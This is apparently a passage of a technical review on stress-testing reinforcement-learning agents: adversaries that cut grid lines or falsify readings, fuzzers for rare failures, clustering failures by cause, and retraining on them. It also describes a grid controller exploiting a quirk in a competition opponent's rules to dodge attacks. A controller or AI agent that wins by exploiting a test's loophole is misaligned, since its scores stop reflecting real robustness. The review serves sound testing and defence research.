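The forward runs have to be long enough to show whether an overload will pass. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a 118-bus grid that makes a similar comparison before every decision, simulating its candidate actions ten minutes ahead. When a line was due to go out of service, ranking the preparations by a short forecast placed some that later failed too high, because the forecast ended before it was clear whether an overload would pass. A test that compares two actions over ten minutes could rank them wrongly for the same reason.

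This method can also miss failures caused by a sequence of errors, because it measures one changed action at a time, with true readings afterwards. If the learned adversary causes a blackout through errors that are each fairly harmless alone, every $H_t$ may be small. The tester would then have to replay whole stretches of the attack, leaving out one disturbance after another to find the ones that the failure depends on.

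### The most destructive adversary causes the fewest degradations

For resilience, Tjhay and colleagues count degradations, the falls in performance from which they measure recovery. The learned adversary did by far the most damage of the three perturbation agents but caused degradations at the lowest rate, 0.38 per 1,000 steps. The degradation rate alone would therefore make it look like the mildest test.

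Early blackouts are a likely reason for the low degradation rate, though this is an inference from the published numbers. Short episodes alone don't explain it, because a rate per 1,000 steps already accounts for length. At less than 30% survival, an episode lasts at most about 2,400 of its 8,064 steps. At 0.38 degradations per 1,000 steps, that comes to fewer than one per episode. The pattern fits an agent that runs normally for a while, suffers one serious fall and blacks out, after which no more degradations can occur. The final fall may not be counted either, if the analysis only recognises a degradation once some recovery follows it.

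An agent that survives milder disturbances keeps running and can dip again, so the rate of dips can make a worse run look better. Suppose one run lasts 8,000 steps and the agent recovers from all eight of its dips, while another ends in a blackout at step 2,000 on its first dip. The first run has 1 dip per 1,000 steps. The second has 0.5, or 0 if the analysis skips dips without recovery.

Recovery times have the same problem. If the average covers only falls that the agent survived, it leaves out the worst cases, and a stronger adversary can make recovery look quicker by turning slow recoveries into blackouts. When patients die before they can recover, medical researchers treat death as a separate outcome instead of dropping those patients. A grid tester could do the same and report, for each perturbation agent, the number of falls, the share that ended in a blackout, and the recovery time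 for the rest. The episode records should also show whether the explanation given here is right. If it is, most of the learned adversary's episodes will end during their first or second fall.

### Did anyone retrain the agent?

The study by Tjhay and colleagues is evidence that perturbation agents can find weaknesses in a grid controller and narrow down where they lie. They did not retrain the controller, so the study provides no evidence that training on those weaknesses would repair them. They also tested only one controller on one small grid, so their results don't show whether substation 9 would cause problems for a different policy on the same network.

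The study came out of AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control that runs from October 2023 to March 2027. Ricardo Bessa, one of the study's three authors, coordinates the project, which has since made the perturbation agents part of its evaluation methods. The project's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, published on CORDIS, the EU's website for research results, covers the year to September 2025. It describes a framework of 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, with perturbation agents for each field that simulate cyberattacks and failures. It does not mention any agent that the project retrained on the results, and no title in the publications list on CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* page refers to such work.

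The project has also used failures for prediction. *AINETUS*, Bessa's presentation of the project's software, describes a component that tries to predict when an agent is about to fail. Such a warning lets a human operator step in, which could prevent a blackout but would leave the policy as fragile as before. Work on adversarial data continues at INESC TEC, the Portuguese institute where Bessa works. In August 2026 its *Research Opportunities* page advertised a position under him that includes guidance on how to "create and use adversarial datasets", which are roughly what a developer would need for retraining. Other groups already train grid agents on deliberately disturbed observations. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026), for example, does this for an agent that regulates voltage.

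The nearest thing to a retraining result is an entry in a 2026 competition that carries the project's name. The competition's opponent disconnects lines in the simulated grid, so it disturbs the environment and not the observations. Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered the 118-bus controller described above, which relies on rules, optimisation and short simulations instead of a learned policy. The learned components they tried had no detectable benefit, and a policy that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. The final controller completed 189 of 208 unseen test scenarios, each lasting a simulated week.

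Part of that success comes from a quirk in the test. The opponent has a fixed set of lines it can attack in each of three regions, and it cancels an attack if any line in that region's set is already out of service. The controller therefore keeps one such line disconnected in each region whenever it can. On 764 practice scenarios, this reduced the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62, and completed scenarios rose from 679 to 706.

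The controller completed 60 scenarios only with the trick and 33 only without it, so the net gain of 27 includes 33 regressions. Disconnecting a line leaves the grid with fewer paths for power, and the controller does not simulate the consequences first. Krame Kadurha and colleagues warn that an attacker able to pick another line could exploit the lost redundancy, and they tested only the competition's own opponent. The controller has become much better at avoiding this opponent's attacks, but not necessarily at withstanding them.

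The competition also included a retraining step, in which entrants could adapt to new data. Krame Kadurha and colleagues used it to reconsider which three lines to keep disconnected. Their program ran the current set and one alternative on the same ten scenarios, and switched only if the average gain was large compared with its variation:

$$\bar{\Delta} > 1.96\,\frac{\hat{\sigma}_{\Delta}}{\sqrt{10}}$$

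Here $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average difference in score and $\hat{\sigma}_{\Delta}$ is the standard deviation of the ten differences. The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution and is a little lenient for such a small sample, where the usual value is 2.26.

In the validation phase, the alternative set scored 16.5 points higher than the original on the ten scenarios used to choose between them, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the program adopted it. On the 208 unseen validation scenarios, the score then rose by only 0.78 points, which is within the noise. When the program repeated the comparison in the final phase, the same alternative scored 4.2 points lower than the original, so the program kept the original. Changing three line numbers is a much smaller intervention than retraining a neural network, but in both cases a change can look far better on the scenarios used to choose it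 than on unseen ones.

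## Search for rare failures and group them by cause

The grid agent's failures under the learned adversary were easy to collect, because the adversary cut its survival time to less than 30%. A well-trained agent in ordinary conditions may fail only once in thousands of episodes. If it fails in 1 episode in 10,000, a tester who runs 1,000 random episodes has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure at all:

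$$(1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.905$$

A developer has to run about 30,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and needs many failures to group them by cause.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured how much random testing it takes to find a rare failure. They trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, and a typical one fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more episodes than the agent's entire training used. They also compared 50 versions of a humanoid saved during training. After a random evaluation of about 500,000 episodes, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so the results gave no way to choose among those 36.

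### How a search works

A search uses the results of earlier tests to choose later ones. It begins with a pool of start cases, such as 1,000 random stretches of terrain for a walking robot. The search program, called a fuzzer, picks a case, alters it slightly, perhaps by making the ground rougher, and runs the agent on it. It then gives the new case a score meant to predict how close the agent is to failing. Cases whose scores suggest that failure is near go into the pool, and the fuzzer picks them more often, so after many rounds most tests are variations on these cases.

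How well a fuzzer works depends on the score that guides it. Many fuzzers use the agent's reward, on the assumption that a low reward means the agent is close to failing. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried this on four agents that failed in only 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill, the failures lie in the middle of a region of low rewards. A fuzzer called MDPFuzz needed 96 tests on average to find the first failure, against 2,177 for random testing. In CartPole, every successful episode earns exactly 500 points, so the reward doesn't distinguish a near failure from an easy success. MDPFuzz needed 2,341 tests there, against 492 for random testing, probably because it kept searching near cases that had shown no sign of danger.

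Lin and colleagues' method, PRT, ignores the reward. The tester works out from the task which cases should be hardest, such as a pole that starts with the most tilt and speed. PRT tries cases near those first and spreads the rest evenly. It found a CartPole failure after 63 tests on average. In Mountain Car, where the tester's guess was slightly off, it needed 444.

Some failures formed solid blocks of neighbouring cases, and others were isolated points. Once a fuzzer has found one failure in a block, it quickly finds more by making small changes to that case, but tests are likely to find an isolated point only if they cover the whole range of cases.

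### Five fuzzers and random testing

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzers with random testing under the same conditions. One of the five, MDPFuzz, alters cases quickly and does best on start cases whose reward is sensitive to small changes. Its original version also modelled how thoroughly the tests had covered the possible states, but *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) advised against this, so Kang and colleagues used an updated version.

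CureFuzz searches for unfamiliar situations by training one network to predict another's output on situations that have already come up. A large prediction error marks a situation as unfamiliar. SeqDivFuzz also looks for variety, and stops a test early if its sequence of states resembles earlier ones. QDFuzz uses quality-diversity search, which sorts cases by how the agent behaves in them and keeps the most dangerous case of each kind. This prevents one type of crash that is easy to find from filling the pool of test cases. G-Model is a generative model that learns what normal test cases look like and then learns to propose cases with unusual endings.

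A fuzzer that can change the terrain freely may build a wall that no robot could climb, and a crash into that wall is not evidence of a weakness in the policy. Kang and colleagues therefore gave each failed case to a second, independently trained policy and counted the crash only if the second policy succeeded, which proved that the case was solvable. These second policies were strong, never failing on the two simpler tasks under random testing and failing in 2.5% of cases on the hardest. However, the check also discards solvable cases that both policies fail, so the count leaves out failures caused by a weakness they share.

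The tested agents were a Mountain Car driver, a two-legged robot crossing rough ground (BipedalWalker) and a car in the city-driving simulator CARLA. They failed in 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of random cases, respectively. Each fuzzer had 12 hours per task, and the table gives averages over five repeats. The last two columns show how many groups Kang and colleagues found when they clustered the crashes by the agent's movements.

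| Fuzzer | Crashes, Mountain Car | Crashes, BipedalWalker | Crashes, CARLA | Groups, BipedalWalker | Groups, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 13.0 | 2.0 |
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 15.8 | 6.2 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 2.0 | 8.4 |

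MDPFuzz found the most crashes on every task, though on Mountain Car it beat random testing by only 2%. Its lead on CARLA is less certain because the standard deviation of its crash count across repeats was 55% of the average.

Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks, ahead of four specialised fuzzers. One reason is that these agents failed in more than 1 in 100 random cases, far more often than those of Lin and colleagues. The 12-hour limit also favoured faster methods. On BipedalWalker, random testing ran about 445,000 tests and QDFuzz only 132,000, but 5.6% of QDFuzz's tests ended in a crash, compared with 3.3% for MDPFuzz and 1.8% for random testing. For a tester limited to a few hundred runs on a real robot, the crash rate matters more than the number of tests a method can run in 12 hours.

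Crash totals can also overstate variety. Two crashes count as different if they have different start cases or follow different trajectories, so thousands of "unique" crashes may be slight variations on a few. On CARLA, MDPFuzz's 291 crashes fell into 2 groups, while G-Model's 188 fell into about 10. On BipedalWalker the loss of variety was much smaller, with 13.0 groups against 15.8 for random testing. Some counts also partly reflect how a fuzzer manages its pool of start cases. CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 BipedalWalker crashes in each of five repeats, the same as the number of start cases, which suggests that it drops a start case after one crash. It ran out of cases to try within eight hours.

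Different fuzzers found crashes from almost entirely different start cases. Kang and colleagues conclude that the fuzzers uncover distinct crash behaviours, and they recommend combining several fuzzers. The recommendation is reasonable, but different start cases are not enough to show that the behaviours are distinct, since two fuzzers can produce the same backward fall on different terrain.

Another of their results suggests that the crashes have a lot in common. They trained a classifier to distinguish normal walking from the last 25 steps before a crash, using BipedalWalker crashes found by one fuzzer. It was at least 93% accurate on data from each of the other fuzzers, compared with about 70% for always answering "no crash". This is only weak evidence of shared causes, because a robot that is about to hit the ground probably looks much the same whatever made it stumble.

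### Predicting failures without running every test

When each test is slow or expensive, a tester can train a model to predict which cases will fail and run only those. But a good agent provides almost no failures to learn from, so Uesato and colleagues trained their predictor on earlier versions of the agent, which fell far more often. For each test, they drew many random starting positions and ran only the one with the highest predicted risk. This cut the median number of episodes needed to find a fall from 110,000 to 33. The method relies on the finished agent failing in ways related to the failures of its earlier versions.

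*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) describes STARLA, a program that uses a failure predictor to help guide a genetic search, which creates new cases by combining pairs of old ones. Each case is a whole episode. STARLA starts with 1,500 random episodes and favours those with low reward, a high predicted chance of failure, or actions that the agent only narrowly preferred to the alternatives.

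STARLA combines two episodes by joining the beginning of one to the end of the other at a point where the agent was in a similar state in both. Two states count as similar if, for every action, the agent's estimates of the return fall into the same band of width $d$, so a larger $d$ makes the comparison coarser. With $d = 1$, about 250,000 CartPole states form 1,035 groups. STARLA also mutates some episodes by slightly changing one state and letting the agent continue from there. A combined episode may be impossible, so STARLA reruns the final candidates and keeps those in which the agent fails. If the agent departs from the planned actions during a rerun, STARLA shows it the planned state instead of the real one, so some of these failures involve a slightly false observation.

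With the same number of test episodes, STARLA found 2,367 failures on CartPole against 1,789 for random testing, and 466 against 390 on Mountain Car. But these failures were common. The CartPole agent failed in about a third of the random test episodes, so the experiment doesn't show that STARLA works on an agent that almost never fails.

### Imagining the episode

*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) predicts failures by simulating the episode inside a neural network. Older predictors estimate the chance of failure from the test configuration alone, such as the layout of a road. DreamTest instead uses the step-by-step log of the agent's training to learn a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next, and to imitate the agent's actions. Given a new road, it predicts several drives from start to finish without running the simulator or the agent.

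The score of a configuration $c$ combines when each imagined episode is likely to end with whether that ending looks like a failure:

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t} p_{k,t}\,\hat{y}_{k,t}$$

$K$ is the number of imagined episodes, $p_{k,t}$ is the predicted probability that episode $k$ ends at step $t$, and $\hat{y}_{k,t}$ is the failure prediction at that step. Suppose one imagined drive has a 70% chance of ending at a sharp bend, where the failure prediction is 0.9, and a 30% chance of reaching the finish, where it is 0.1. That drive contributes 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66. The scores only rank the configurations, so a score of 0.66 does not mean that 66% of such roads cause a failure.

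Xu and colleagues tested three agents: one that parks a car, one that keeps a humanoid upright, and DonkeyCar, which drives using a camera. Each method could propose 50 configurations, which the researchers then ran in the real simulator. They repeated this ten times and counted only failures that were not already in the training log.

| New failures in 50 runs | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
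| DreamTest, best search method | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best older predictor, best search method | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Best method without a predictor in the same group of tests | 5.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 |

The first two rows use the average prediction of ten separately trained models. The third row's parking figure comes from INDAGO-NEXUS, which uses a predictor internally, although the study lists it with the non-predictor methods. The difference between the first two rows is statistically significant for parking and DonkeyCar but not for humanoid. No search method was best everywhere. On parking, adjusting known failures step by step found more than twice as many new failures as ranking random configurations, but on DonkeyCar ranking did far better.

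Imagining the episode helped most when the outcome depended on a long series of decisions. When Xu and colleagues removed this step but kept the rest of the trained model, a measure of how well the model ranked DonkeyCar failures above successes dropped from 0.393 to 0.177. For the humanoid, the measure hardly changed, from 0.210 to 0.205, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the humanoid falls.

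Xu and colleagues also identify two ways earlier evaluations could mislead. The first is that the results in a training log may be out of date, because the agent may have improved since they were recorded. When they reran 4,547 logged parking cases with the finished agent, 71 of the recorded failures, about three in five, had become successes, and 20 successes had become failures. The failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the same case can end differently from one run to the next. A developer should still rerun old failures, preferably several times, before training on them.

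A search can also rediscover failures the tester already knows about. On DonkeyCar, a genetic search guided by DreamTest produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33.0 of them were exact copies of failures in the log, because the search had started from those failures and stayed there. Even the remaining cases may not be usefully new, because a configuration counts as new if a single number in it differs after rounding to four decimal places.

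### From a pile of failures to failure modes

A developer can't investigate 11,945 crashes one at a time, but clustering their trajectories sorts them into groups of similar crashes. Kang and colleagues examined two BipedalWalker crashes from each of two groups. In the pair from one group, the robot was moving slowly, lost its support and fell forwards. In the pair from the other, it leaned back, failed to regain its footing and fell backwards. A developer can then collect training cases for both kinds of fall.

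But four crashes are a small sample, and the clustering is based on how the robot moved rather than what caused the crash. Two backward falls may look identical even if a high step caused one and a mistimed push caused the other. The groups also depend on what the tester records. Xu and colleagues describe each humanoid fall only by the height of the torso over time, so a forward and a backward fall at the same speed would look the same. The tester also has to choose the number of groups, so they report results for every number from 2 to 40. They call such clusters proxies for distinct faults and root causes.

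Rules are easier to interpret than clusters. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained decision trees, which classify a case through a series of yes-or-no questions, to separate failed episodes from successful ones based on which groups of similar states the agent passed through. Under one CartPole rule, an episode fails if it includes two particular groups and lacks a third. In the first two, the cart is near the right edge of the track and the pole leans sharply to the right, so the agent can save the pole only by pushing the cart over the edge. In the third, the cart still has room and the pole leans only a little, so the agent can recover.

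The rule describes what the danger looks like, but once it applies, failure is nearly inevitable. The mistake was probably an earlier decision that let the cart drift towards the edge, and a developer can't identify that decision from the rule because the rule leaves out the order of events. To find it, the developer has to work backwards through the episode and try different actions at earlier steps.

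The rules' accuracy is also less impressive than it looks. On CartPole, where half the episodes in the data were failures, the median precision was 98.75%, meaning that nearly all the episodes the rules marked as failures were failures. If only 1 in 1,000 episodes were failures, a rule with the same error rates would be right only about 7% of the time when it predicted one. The failures also came from STARLA's search and the successes from random runs, so a tree could score well partly by detecting which method had produced an episode.

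### Looking for fragile parameters

The map of the grid agent's weak spots pointed to inputs, but a tester can also look for weak points inside the network. In a 2025 study, ul Abdeen and Jin (2025), in *Fragile, Robust, and Antifragile*, set groups of a policy's parameters to zero and measured the change in return:

$$S = J(\pi_{\text{filtered}}) - J(\pi)$$

They called the removed parameters fragile if the return fell, robust if it stayed about the same, and antifragile if it rose. They chose which parameters to remove by size, taking out all the small ones, all the large ones or a narrow band in between. They then repeated the test while an attack distorted the agent's observations, and compared the policy with parameters removed to the original under the same attack.

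On three simulated walking and running robots, removing the small parameters badly hurt performance. This is unsurprising because most parameters were small, so the filter removed most of the network. Removing only the largest parameters improved the return of two robots, Hopper and Walker2D, over part of the range, both with and without the attack. Hopper's improvement under attack is hard to interpret because the attack had already brought the original policy's return close to zero, so almost any change could look like a gain.

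The study does not link any group of parameters to a particular failure. A developer could look for such a link by replaying recorded forward and backward falls with the same parameters removed. If the backward falls stopped and the forward falls continued, those parameters would be a reasonable place to look for the cause. Changing them might still not be a safe repair, because the agent may need them on other terrain.

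### Testing a suspected cause

Language models can suggest causes directly. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025), a model that reads images and text writes a plausible cause for each of a robot's recorded failures. A language model then groups these explanations into failure modes. This can group failures that look different but have the same explanation. If an explanation is wrong, however, the grouping repeats the mistake.

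*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests the suspected cause of a language-model agent's failure before accepting it. Suppose an agent analyses a spreadsheet correctly but never saves the report, and the suspected trigger is the requirement to deliver a file after a calculation. The program builds new tasks that keep this requirement and change the rest, for example by replacing the spreadsheet with a database. If there are at least three new tasks and the same error recurs in at least two-thirds of them, the program attributes it to the agent. If the error never recurs, the program treats it as specific to the original task.

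The method turned 1,244 failures into 536 descriptions of failure modes, and human reviewers accepted 90% of the descriptions assigned to failures. The test of the cause is fairly lenient, because the program can run each new task several times and a single recurrence is enough to count. All the new tasks also contain the suspected trigger, so the test can't show whether the error goes away when the trigger is removed.

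A stronger test would keep the suspected cause while varying the other conditions, and also change the suspected cause alone. If a high step seems to cause a walking robot's backward falls, the tester can keep the step and vary the rest of the terrain, then restore the original terrain and lower only the step. If the falls continue in the first set of tests and stop in the second, the developer has good evidence that the step contributes to the falls and knows what to vary in the training cases.

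## Feed the failures back into training

Once a tester has good evidence that high steps cause a walking robot's backward falls, the developer can replay the recorded falls more often during training, start new episodes shortly before the falls, train the robot against an adversary that keeps causing them, or choose training terrain on which the robot can still improve a lot. The developer can also keep the data the same and change the training program's settings.

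### Replay recorded failures more often

Many training programs store experience as *transitions*, each of which records one step: the observation, the action, the reward and the next observation. The program repeatedly draws a random batch of transitions and adjusts the policy to fit them. Giving failure transitions extra weight makes the program draw them more often. If there are $n_f$ failure transitions with weight $w$ and $n_o$ ordinary ones with weight 1, the failures' share of the samples is

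$$\frac{w\,n_f}{w\,n_f + n_o}$$

If 1,000 failure transitions each have weight 20 and 99,000 ordinary ones each have weight 1, the failures make up 20,000 / 119,000, or 16.8%, of the total weight. Without the extra weight, they would make up 1%.

Kang and colleagues retrained their two-legged robot in this way on the crashes each fuzzer found. They combined 10,000 crash transitions at weight 10 with 90,000 ordinary transitions from the agent's original training, so crashes made up 52.6% of the samples. They then made 50,000 small updates without running any new episodes. The method therefore takes little compute and suits a developer who has plenty of logs but a slow simulator, provided the training algorithm can learn from stored data.

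The ordinary transitions are meant to stop the agent from forgetting what it could already do, but they didn't fully succeed. On 1,000 random cases kept aside for testing, the original agent failed 16. Retraining on MDPFuzz's crashes fixed 12 of those failures but created 9 new ones, leaving 13. Retraining on crashes from random testing fixed 10 and created 20.

Such results are mixed partly because a record of a failure does not show the right action. If the robot lifted its foot too late at a high step, the record is evidence against lifting it at that moment, but doesn't show what would have worked instead. The program will switch to whichever action it now rates highest, and it may have estimated that rating from other terrain. In a live episode, the robot would try the action and the program would correct the rating, which it can't do by updating on stored data alone.

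*Where RL Breaks* (2026) points out that when language models are trained to reason with reinforcement learning, they learn how to continue from a given state only from the continuations they try there. In the training method the paper describes, a group of attempts that all fail provides no learning signal. For robots, a person can supply the missing action by taking over from the recorded failure state, as in *FailPoint-X* (2026).

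Even data on which actions work may not be enough. Krame Kadurha and colleagues trained models for their grid controller to predict whether the grid would survive later line failures after each candidate action. The models ranked the candidates only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.57 to 0.61, where random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

Extra weight on failures can also make an agent too cautious. Suppose an action works 99 times in 100 and fails once through bad luck. At weight 20, that failure makes up 16.8% of the action's samples, so the program learns to rate the action as if it failed about one time in six. The program can compensate by making a smaller update for each overweighted sample, but this removes much of the emphasis the weight was meant to add.

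### Start episodes shortly before the failure

A developer with a simulator can let the agent try alternative actions in the situations that led to failure. The simulator saves its state some time before each failure, and some training episodes begin from these saved states instead of the usual start. The current policy continues from there and is trained on the results.

*BlinkMimic* (2026), which trains a humanoid to copy recorded movements, shows why this kind of practice can matter more than replay. When trained on the hardest clip alone, the humanoid failed all 16 test runs up to iteration 1,000 and none of 128 from iteration 1,250 on, so it could learn the movement. When it trained on 40 clips together, only 0.6% to 1.5% of episodes started in the ten seconds before the hard spot, and the failures persisted. Adding real data from the failure points to its learned world model did not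 reduce them. Replaying some experience more often than the rest did not shorten training either.

The saved state has to come before the mistake, because an agent that starts with the cart already at the edge of the track, as in the CartPole failures described earlier, would learn little. Starting far too early wastes most of the episode on things the agent already does well.

*Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (Chen and Xie, 2026) presents a training method built around this choice. Slay the Spire 2 is a card game in three acts, and a winning run at the highest difficulty takes several hundred decisions. In an early measurement, the last act's boss fight accounted for 7% of one agent's decisions and 59% of its losses. Chen and Xie's program can return to any earlier point by replaying the same random seed and actions.

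They divided the game into 12 situations: the start of each act and the first decision of three kinds of fight in each act. When the agent loses a fight, 65% of the blame goes to the fight and 35% to the start of the act, since poor choices of cards may have doomed the agent long before. Half of all episodes begin from a saved state, if one is available. The program chooses the situation with probability

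$$p(s) = \frac{L(s)/\sum_j L(j) + 0.02}{1.24}$$

where $L(s)$ is a running total of the blame for situation $s$ that gives recent losses more weight. The 0.02 keeps every situation in practice, and dividing by 1.24 makes the 12 probabilities add up to 1. Within a situation, the program favours saved states from which the agent sometimes wins and sometimes loses. Each state has weight $0.1 + 4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the estimated chance of losing, so a state that the agent loses half the time has weight 1.1 and one that it almost always loses has a weight close to 0.1.

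To test the method, Chen and Xie trained 18 agents from scratch at the lowest difficulty, nine for each of two characters. A third of the agents always started from the beginning, a third also restarted from situations chosen evenly, and a third restarted according to the losses. All 18 then played the same 1,024 unseen games. With the character Regent, agents whose restarts were guided by losses won 10.55% of games on average, against 6.97% for each of the other two groups, and they beat the agents with evenly spread restarts for all three random initialisations. With Silent, the three averages were between 5.2% and 5.6%, and which of the two restart methods did better depended on the initialisation.

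For Regent, then, the gain came from choosing where to restart, because restarting by itself did not help. Three initialisations are too few to say how large the gain would usually be. The methods used equal numbers of training decisions, but the restarts also took extra simulator time because the program replayed nearly one old decision for every two new ones. A simulator that can save and reload its full state avoids most of this extra time. On a physical robot, someone would have to recreate the situation by hand.

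Counting losses can also focus practice on the wrong part of a task. In an example from the same paper, an agent has to pass two stages to win. Its success rates are 60% and 50%, so it wins 30% of games. It loses 40% of games in the first stage and 30% in the second, which fewer games reach. Going by losses, the agent should practise the first stage. But raising the first success rate by 10 points would lift the overall rate to 35%, while the same gain in the second would lift it to 36%.

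Practice can also become too narrow. The highest difficulty ends with two boss fights in a row, so Chen and Xie tried training that concentrated on the second, repeated each practised fight four times and added a reward for its result. Regent then won 102 of 1,024 complete games, compared with 138 after the same amount of ordinary further training. Another character's results were about the same under both methods. Developers therefore still need to test agents from the normal start, even if the agents improve in the practised fight.

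Longer training at the highest difficulty, with restarts guided by losses, worked better. Wins with the character Ironclad rose from 317 to 399 in 2,560 games, but there was no comparison group, so the restarts may not have caused the improvement. At the lowest difficulty, the same agent's wins fell from 479 to 460 out of 512. This drop is small but consistent with forgetting, since the agent had stopped practising at that difficulty.

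A common remedy is rehearsal, or continuing to train on some of the earlier tasks. *Where It Breaks* (2026) describes a Pac-Man agent, built on a vision-language model, that trained in seven stages of increasing difficulty. A small share of each stage's training went to the previous stage. In the final stage, some episodes began from states saved before the agent's deaths, including deaths in games that it went on to win. The developers used these restarts only in that stage because small changes in the restart position could make the rest of the game much easier, which made the difficulty of the earlier stages hard to judge. Developers of the Go program KataGo similarly started some training games from positions that an adversary had exploited.

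### Train against an adversary

Recorded failures go out of date as the policy changes. An adversary can keep producing new ones. In adversarial training, the developer looks for the policy that does best against the adversary that hurts it most:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\nu}\; J(\pi, \nu)$$

Here $J(\pi,\nu)$ is the agent's expected return when it follows policy $\pi$ and the adversary follows policy $\nu$.

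Nobody can check every pair of policies, so programs approximate the solution by training the adversary and the agent in turn. They first freeze the agent and train the adversary to lower the agent's return. Then they freeze the adversary, train the agent to raise its return, and repeat the cycle. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* introduced this approach in 2017 to help policies cope with differences between simulation and reality, which it treated as extra forces acting on the system.

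According to *Efficiently Improving the Robustness of RL Agents against Strongest Adversaries*, learning a strong adversary doubles both the computation and the amount of experience that training needs. The adversary can also improve so quickly that the agent loses every episode within seconds and has no successes to learn from. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* notes that in systems that are hard to stabilise, learning to disrupt is easier than learning to control, and that too strong an adversary can make the final policy less robust.

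For this reason, developers usually restrict the adversary. Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, designed an opponent for a grid-control competition that could disconnect one of ten listed lines for four hours each day. It picked the time at random and favoured lines carrying more current than usual. It did not learn, partly because there were no reliable and varied agents to train it against.

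Omnes and colleagues then compared three agents from that competition with one from an earlier competition that had no opponent. On a 200-point scale, adding the opponent lowered the three agents' scores by 10 to 29 points and the other agent's by 39. The agents came from different teams and had different designs, though, so the opponent in the later competition is only one possible reason for the gap. A second test simulated the loss of each line in turn and checked for overloads before the agent could respond. Only one of the three agents did clearly better on this test than a program that just reconnects lines.

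Pan, Lee and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021). They used the design of an agent from KAIST, a South Korean university, that had won a grid-control competition in 2020. Their adversary was a reinforcement learning agent that could disconnect one line every 50 steps, or about every four hours. It could choose from about a sixth of the lines, none of which would cause an immediate blackout if disconnected.

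They trained the grid agent for 100 rounds without an adversary, then for 100 rounds against an adversary that they had trained once and frozen. This takes less compute than alternating between training the agent and the adversary, and they cited earlier evidence that alternating is slow and does not make agents more robust. For comparison, they trained other agents against two attackers that did not learn, one that cut lines at random and one that favoured heavily loaded lines. The table gives the average number of steps each agent survived, out of 864 (three days).

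| Attacker used in training | No attack | Random attacker | Load-based attacker | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Load-based | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned adversary | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against the learned adversary helped far more than training against either of the simpler attackers, which left the agent at least as vulnerable to the learned adversary as before. Training against the learned adversary also raised the agent's score without attacks from 41.2 to 56.3, on a scale from −100 to 100 where an agent that does nothing scores 0. Adversarial training therefore does not always reduce ordinary performance, perhaps because coping with a lost line is also useful practice for busy days.

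The repaired agent was still far from safe. Under the learned adversary, it blacked out after about 28 hours on average and scored −39. The test used only ten scenarios. Some of the improvement may also come from longer training alone, if the unrepaired agent did not get the same 100 extra rounds.

The choice of test attackers also limits the result. The adversary in the last column had learned to beat the original agent, and Pan and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the repaired one. The other two attackers provide better evidence because they were new to the repaired agent, but they also cut single lines from the same list. The experiment shows that the agent became better at handling the loss of those lines.

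*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* trains a voltage controller against false readings instead of lost lines. Once an hour, the controller sets batteries, solar inverters and other equipment on a simulated network with 123 buses. An attacker can shift each voltage reading by up to 0.1, where 1 is the normal voltage. The safe range is 0.95 to 1.05, so a normal voltage can appear to be well outside it.

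The study used two attacks that compute a harmful change from the policy's own network. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) refines the change over 20 steps. Training ran for 9,000 episodes, and the attacks began only at episode 1,000, with a probability of 50%, because strong attacks early in training can make learning unstable. The agent was attacked during its original training, but a developer could apply the same procedure to a finished agent.

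In 50 test episodes under PGD, the controller trained without attacks let voltages leave the safe range 5,437 times. The one trained with FGSM had 257 of these violations under PGD, and the one trained with PGD had none under either PGD or FGSM. With PGD training, average reward under PGD rose from −19.96 to −8.49. Reward without an attack also rose slightly, from −7.11 to −6.73, but the study trained only one controller of each kind, so a difference this small could be chance. The controller trained without attacks had 650 violations even without an attack, so it was a weak starting point, and some of the improvement may simply reflect better training.

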